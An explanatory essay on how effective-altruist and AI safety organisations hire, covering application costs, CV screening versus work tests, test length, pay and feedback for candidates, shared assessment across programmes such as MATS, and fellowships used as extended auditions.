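A hiring manager who commented on *After one year of applying for EA jobs* had filled about 20 earlier jobs in 20 to 40 hours each. Hiring for an effective-altruist job then took eight months and hundreds of hours, and the manager guessed that candidates had spent over a thousand hours. Both people who got offers were among the manager's early favourites, according to notes made at the time. The manager planned to hire much faster next time, but one round is little evidence that early impressions are reliable.

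### Competition for places

MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, according to Kidd, its co-leader. The 2025 figure is about 7% among applicants who completed every stage. For summer 2026, MATS made offers to 5.7% of applicants. This doesn't necessarily mean getting in had become easier, because the 2026 figure may exclude unfinished applications. MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports that completed applications rose from 1,296 in the previous cohort to 2,210. MATS has since added an autumn cohort, which creates more places each year.

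Ordinary jobs can be just as competitive. *Is it still hard to get a job in EA?* (Centre for Effective Altruism, 2022) reports an average of 54 applications per job across 12 vacancies. The Centre made offers to about 1.9% of applicants for its seven main jobs.

Someone with a 5% chance of an offer per application would need 14 applications for an even chance of at least one offer. Strong candidates have better odds but may still need to apply repeatedly. *On failing to get EA jobs*, a pseudonymous 2024 account by Ávila, lists 18 rejections, most in the first round and many from AI safety programmes. Ávila later received about nine more rejections and three acceptances.

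### Test everyone or screen first?

If 300 people apply for one job, giving them all a three-hour test takes 900 applicant hours. If staff first read the CVs and advance only 60 people, the test takes 180 applicant hours. At five minutes to read each CV and 20 minutes to review each test, screening also cuts staff time from 100 hours to 45.

An organization that screens applicants by CV instead of by test rejects more people who would do the job well. Suppose 30 of the 300 applicants would do the job very well. If CV ratings correlate with performance at 0.20, the 60 applicants with the best CVs would include about nine of those 30. If test scores correlate with performance at 0.33, the average for work samples in the 2022 figures, the 60 applicants with the best scores would include about 12.

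An employer filling one job doesn't need to find all 30, though. The table shows how well its hire should perform, in standard deviations above the average applicant, assuming that CV ratings and test scores are unrelated.

| Method | Applicant hours | Staff hours | Expected performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test all 300, hire the top scorer | 900 | 100 | 0.95 |
| Pick 60 applicants at random, then test | 180 | 20 | 0.77 |
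| Pass the best 60 CVs, then test | 180 | 45 | 1.04 |
| Test all 300, combine scores with CV ratings | 900 | 125 | 1.11 |

Screening CVs and then testing gives a slightly better result than the test alone, because the CVs add information. The screen is worthwhile if CV ratings correlate with performance at about 0.13 or more. Screening on years of experience, which correlates at 0.07, wouldn't be enough, but a careful look at past work might be. The last method finds the best person but takes 720 more applicant hours.

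A short first test is a reasonable compromise. Giving all 300 applicants a 30-minute test and the best 60 a three-hour test would take 330 applicant hours, and people with unusual CVs would get a chance to show what they can do. EAF's first form had 13 long questions, and EAF later decided that three to five would be enough.

### How long should a test be?

One professional with 15 years' experience, a full-time job and a family complained about a paid test that took seven hours. The tests they had seen before typically took about four. The pay mattered less to them than losing two free evenings or a whole weekend day, and the length made them less keen to apply.

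A recruiter at Open Philanthropy replied that longer tests gave hiring managers valuable information. The recruiter agreed that returns must diminish eventually, but thought this might not happen until seven or eight hours for some complex jobs. Employers should still ask regularly whether they could shorten a test without losing much information.

A rough calculation favours shorter tests. Suppose a two-hour test correlates with performance at 0.33, and two such tests correlate with each other at 0.60. Extending the test to seven hours with more tasks of the same kind would raise its correlation with performance to

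0.33 × √(3.5 / (1 + 2.5 × 0.60)) ≈ 0.39.

Five more hours per candidate is a lot to ask for that gain, unless few people take the test. A longer test is easier to justify if candidates spend the extra time on a different kind of work, such as revising an analysis after criticism.

Tests without a firm time limit can take candidates longer than expected. Open Philanthropy once told candidates that a note-writing test had taken people two to eight hours. *After one year of applying for EA jobs* was written by a candidate who spent 16 hours on it. Three other candidates spent 8, 16 and 24 hours. Open Philanthropy called the missing limit an oversight and added one to its instructions.

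### A year of applications

The same author applied for 20 positions in a year and received no offers. The applications took the equivalent of seven to eight full-time weeks, including 50 hours for one research programme. The author had ranked 16th among about 6,000 German medical students and had eight peer-reviewed publications.

The author complained mainly about expectations. They had read that effective-altruist organizations badly needed talent and assumed it would be easy to get a job. Invitations to apply raised these expectations further. One friend described a personalized invitation as close to a job offer, although the employer had probably sent many. The author suggested that employers publish the number of past applicants, the number of personal invitations and the likely length of the process.

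Several people defended demanding assessments. One argued that employers have good reason to examine plausible candidates closely when the choice matters a great deal. The hiring manager who took eight months had feared a bad hire more than usual, partly because dismissing someone in a small community could damage the organization's reputation. Muehlhauser admitted that Open Philanthropy probably rejected many people who would have suited the job, but found it hard to reject fewer of them without also hiring more unsuitable people.

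Others pointed out that long job searches are common elsewhere. Academics may apply for 50 jobs, and one commenter had gone through an equally long, unpaid process at a hedge fund. But the partner of a software developer considered four to eight hours normal when applying for a professional job.

Employers can also point to how few candidates withdraw at the Centre for Effective Altruism and Open Philanthropy. This shows that candidates tolerate the process, but not that they find it reasonable. Another commenter thought organizations could run such demanding rounds only because many applicants were strongly committed to the cause.

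The argument that hiring mistakes are costly justifies assessing the last few candidates thoroughly, but it does little to justify giving long tasks to applicants with a 2% chance of getting the job.

### Pay and feedback

Four of the 20 application processes paid the author. Another applicant in the discussion spent about 70 hours applying to several organizations in 2018 and received $1,530, or roughly $22 an hour. A separate trial that led to a job paid that applicant another $1,500. The longest unpaid test came from the only employer outside effective altruism, a news organization.

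At $50 an hour, paying for the three-hour test in the example would cost $45,000 for 300 candidates and $9,000 for 60. Some small organizations can't afford either amount, and one commenter proposed making payment the norm for those that can. An employer that can't pay could ask candidates for existing work instead.

Candidates rarely learn much from a rejection. The author usually got feedback only after reaching the last stage, and it mostly amounted to being told that someone else was better. Ávila would have welcomed one sentence giving the main reason for a rejection, even if it hurt. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, updated in September 2026, offers templates and argues that a rejection should at least direct people to other opportunities and ways to build their skills.

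Writing a sentence of feedback to each of the 60 people who took the test would take three hours of staff time, at three minutes each. Making the feedback accurate is harder. Muehlhauser said that a medium or low score on a test late in the hiring process often left Open Philanthropy with no idea whether the person would suit the job. An honest employer might tell such a candidate which part of the test went badly and that the result is weak evidence about their ability.

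### Sharing the work of assessment

Much of the work of assessment is repeated. In late 2025, at least five organizations working on or near AI were hiring for similar operations jobs at once, and one applicant had to answer variations of the same questions for each. *What happens after the career advice* proposes a common application and a shared record of each candidate's progress.

Some organizations already share results informally. Open Philanthropy reused one candidate's tests from GiveWell, then passed the candidate's name to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which hired them. The organizations asked permission first. The summer 2024 MATS applicant avoided another coding test by submitting a recent CodeSignal score from an application to Anthropic.

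MATS shares assessment on a much larger scale. Until summer 2026, each stream reviewed its own applicants. The new central review rejected 1,187 people after the first screen, before they reached the streams. If each of them would otherwise have spent 12 hours answering the streams' questions, the central review saved applicants about 14,000 hours and saved mentors a lot of reading.

Even with the central review, most people who accepted an offer joined one of their top three streams. According to MATS's *B2 — Stream–applicant matching*, 66 of 108 did. Another 18 apparently hadn't submitted a ranked list, so the share among the 90 who had was 73%.

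A single score can't suit every stream. MATS found that interpretability streams gave a lot of weight to mathematics and research skills, while control and oversight streams gave more to software engineering and soft skills. MATS's formula is a compromise between them, so an ideal candidate for one stream can fall below the common pass mark.

Constellation, the nonprofit that runs Astra, screens applicants for several organizations. It manages applications and interviews for Anthropic's fellowship, and its staff also support OpenAI's. In its *Talent Fellows / Contractors* listing, Constellation offered $50 to $100 an hour for people to review more than 10,000 applications and match candidates with employers such as Anthropic and METR. At 15 minutes per application, a first reading would cost $125,000 to $250,000, which is cheap if it replaces separate screening by a dozen employers.

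### Fellowships as long auditions

A fellowship gives employers months of evidence about candidates while they are paid to produce research. Over 40% of Anthropic's first fellows joined the company. Constellation says over 80% of Astra's first cohort now work full-time in AI safety, and MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 work in the field. Some of these people would have found such jobs anyway, so the figures don't show how much the fellowships helped.

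A fellowship is an expensive hiring test. MATS offers each fellow a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 of computing, which comes to about $5.2 million for 120 fellows before housing, food and mentors' time. The research fellows produce has to justify most of that expense. If employers come to expect a fellowship, the short tests used to select fellows will also determine who gets hired.

### When one mistake closes many doors

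Suppose five employers each have a 60% chance of wrongly rejecting a particular good candidate. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five reject the candidate is about 8%. If they all rely on one shared assessment, the chance is 60%. Sharing would save time that the employers could spend on assessing people more carefully, but even if that cut the error rate to 40%, the candidate would be about five times as likely to be rejected by all five as with separate assessments. In practice, employers make some of the same mistakes, so separate assessments protect candidates less than this calculation suggests.

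When an able candidate is rejected, the field loses less than the candidate does, because another able person may take the place. The field loses more if the shared test consistently screens out the same kind of person, such as slow coders with excellent research taste.

Astra and OpenAI's own fellowship both rejected the autumn 2026 applicant before OpenAI's stream at MATS accepted them. If the three programmes had relied on a single decision, the applicant might never have got an interview. People rejected by MATS can also reapply. About 26% of applicants for summer 2026 had applied before, and streams ranked them more often than first-time applicants.

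Ávila was willing to let organizations share a CV for up to a year, but not test results or evaluations, because one failure could then affect every application. Sharing no results would give up most of the savings, so it might be better to share test answers and a separate score for each skill, without an overall verdict. Each employer could then apply its own weights and pass mark. Candidates should be able to see what organizations share about them, withhold it without penalty, and replace old scores by taking a new test.
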